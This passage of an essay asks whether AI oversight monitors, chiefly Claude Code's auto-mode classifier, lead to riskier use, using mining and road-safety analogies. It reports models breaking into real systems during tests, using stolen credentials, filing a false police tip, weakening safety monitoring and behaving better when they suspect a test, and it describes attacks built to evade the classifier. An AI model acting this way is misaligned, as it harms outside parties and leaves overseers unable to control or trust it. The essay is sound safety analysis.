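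Auto mode, which Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2026, is closer to the lamp and the brakes because it is a new device that people can respond to. A second AI model, a classifier, takes over approvals. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway it into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

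The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had been shown, which gives a rough estimate of its engineering effect. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The table shows what would happen if the number of dangerous commands also rose by 25%.

| | Dangerous commands attempted | Commands that get through |
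|---|---|---|
| Approval by the testers | 1,000 | 864 |
| Auto mode, same amount of work | 1,000 | 110 |
| Auto mode, 25% more work | 1,250 | 138 |

The extra work would cancel about 4% of the gain (an offset share of 0.04). Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel all of it. The 4% may be too high, because the calculation attributes the whole 25% to auto mode and the customers who adopted it may already have been more productive. It could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the work stays as dangerous as before, and an agent that runs unattended for hours may make more serious mistakes than one that stops every few minutes.

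The benefit also depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Someone who had been skipping all the checks would still be much safer with auto mode, but someone who had reviewed every command and caught 90% of the dangerous ones would be less safe. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers.

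Data from real use also support auto mode, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If people used auto mode for riskier work and the system flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the overall rate of harm would have been the same in both groups. Webb's rollover figures for stability control have the same weakness.

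The clearest sign of riskier use is the change in Anthropic's advice. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments, because the classifier might still let some risky actions through. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Its main remaining caution was that people should still review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on) themselves. It also promoted auto mode as a way to leave agents working for hours. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, was already using it to run research agents overnight.

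Anthropic had strengthened the classifier in the meantime. The classifier then missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to get past it, down from 12%. Anthropic gave agents more freedom because it had the classifier to monitor them, and still more as the classifier improved. This is consistent with offsetting behaviour, but nothing published so far shows that the added freedom cancelled much of the classifier's safety benefit.

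Researchers with access to Anthropic's records could help settle this by studying the introduction of auto mode. It became the default on individual and team plans in August, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers could compare how work and harm changed on the two kinds of plan while the defaults differed, much as Cohen and Einav compared states with and without belt laws. They would need to count everyone on each plan, including people who switched back to manual approval, so that users' choices did not distort the result.

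### Pauses and restarts after the 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The testers had run the models without their usual safeguards to test their capabilities. They had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left them connected. Fortune (2026) reports that in one test, 15 real systems installed a software package from the exercise, and Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials.

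Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the environment itself. The company had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Coal owners had similarly trusted lamps and neglected ventilation. The supposedly sealed environment made it seem safe to run a model without its other protections. The company had a better reason to do this than the coal owners did, however, because measuring what a model could do without its safeguards requires turning them off.

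Anthropic responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also briefly paused its own tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It then resumed the tests and most of the training.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude working around restrictions on data and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but in October it cut back again, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the ban will last until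 the company confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that oversight tools only make companies bolder, but they are conditional, and a new monitor ends them. Whether riskier use then offsets the monitor's safety gain depends on how much access the company allows compared with before the pause. If Anthropic restores the old level of access and the monitor works, it keeps the whole gain. It loses part of the gain only if it allows more access than before. Anthropic seems to have kept some of the gain at least in the cybersecurity tests, which resumed under stricter rules with several layers of protection.

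Anthropic had also slowed some work before the incidents became known. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The company slowed down partly because it had been producing training environments faster than it could check them and its internal use of agents had outgrown its older controls. In these cases, riskier use came before better oversight, so better oversight can't have caused it.

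OpenAI made changes too, including a new monitoring system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused some training and releases that summer, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither was stopping. Monitors can fail, as miners' safety lamps did. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

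### How far the comparison with mines and roads holds

AI oversight most resembles mining in that the company using the safety device chooses how much risk to take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. A company can buy a better monitor without giving its agents more access, just as a coal owner could buy Davy lamps without reopening an abandoned pit.

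The people who bear the risk may have no say in that choice and, unlike miners who knew their pit was gassy, may not know of the danger. On 18 July 2026 a Claude model that Anthropic was testing submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it only when the company told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator had acted on it. None of the organisations affected by the intrusions in the three July disclosures had noticed them either.

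Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, defend comparisons between AI and older industries more generally. They argue that AI is not too new for the lessons of disasters such as the Challenger explosion to apply, and that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines. They also warn that accepting a manufacturer's word that a component rarely fails gives people a false sense of control. This is a reason for caution about auto mode, because most of the figures on it come from the company that makes both the agent and the classifier.

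The analogy could mislead partly because mine owners were showing restraint before the lamp arrived, while many AI users were not before auto mode. Trammell's model produces an offset only when a developer is showing restraint. The same should be true of users, since someone who already lets an agent run any command can't become much less cautious. Riskier use may therefore offset a smaller share of the safety gain from auto mode than from the lamp, at least among people who had been skipping the checks.

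Oversight tools also reveal danger, as the lamp's flame revealed gas. After finding a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no other case as severe. Such searches made the company more cautious by leading to the pauses. A clean result could make it less cautious, and the break-in missed by the first search is a reason not to rely too much on such a result.

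The biggest difference from safety lamps and radar is that an AI model can change its behavior in response to oversight, which firedamp and fog cannot do. Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected that it was being tested, according to Upstox. Anthropic called this moderate and did not think the effect had hidden important problems.

Training can make this worse if it rewards a model for getting past a monitor. Anthropic therefore modified its training classifier so as not to give the model a reason to evade it. It also tries not to train on the model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide what it is doing.

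If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, the statistics can also look like offsetting behaviour. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of the harm in tests but only 60% in real use, because the model changes its behaviour when it detects a test. Treating the test result as the engineering effect would give an offset share of one-third, even if the company gave the model no extra access and its staff were as careful as before.
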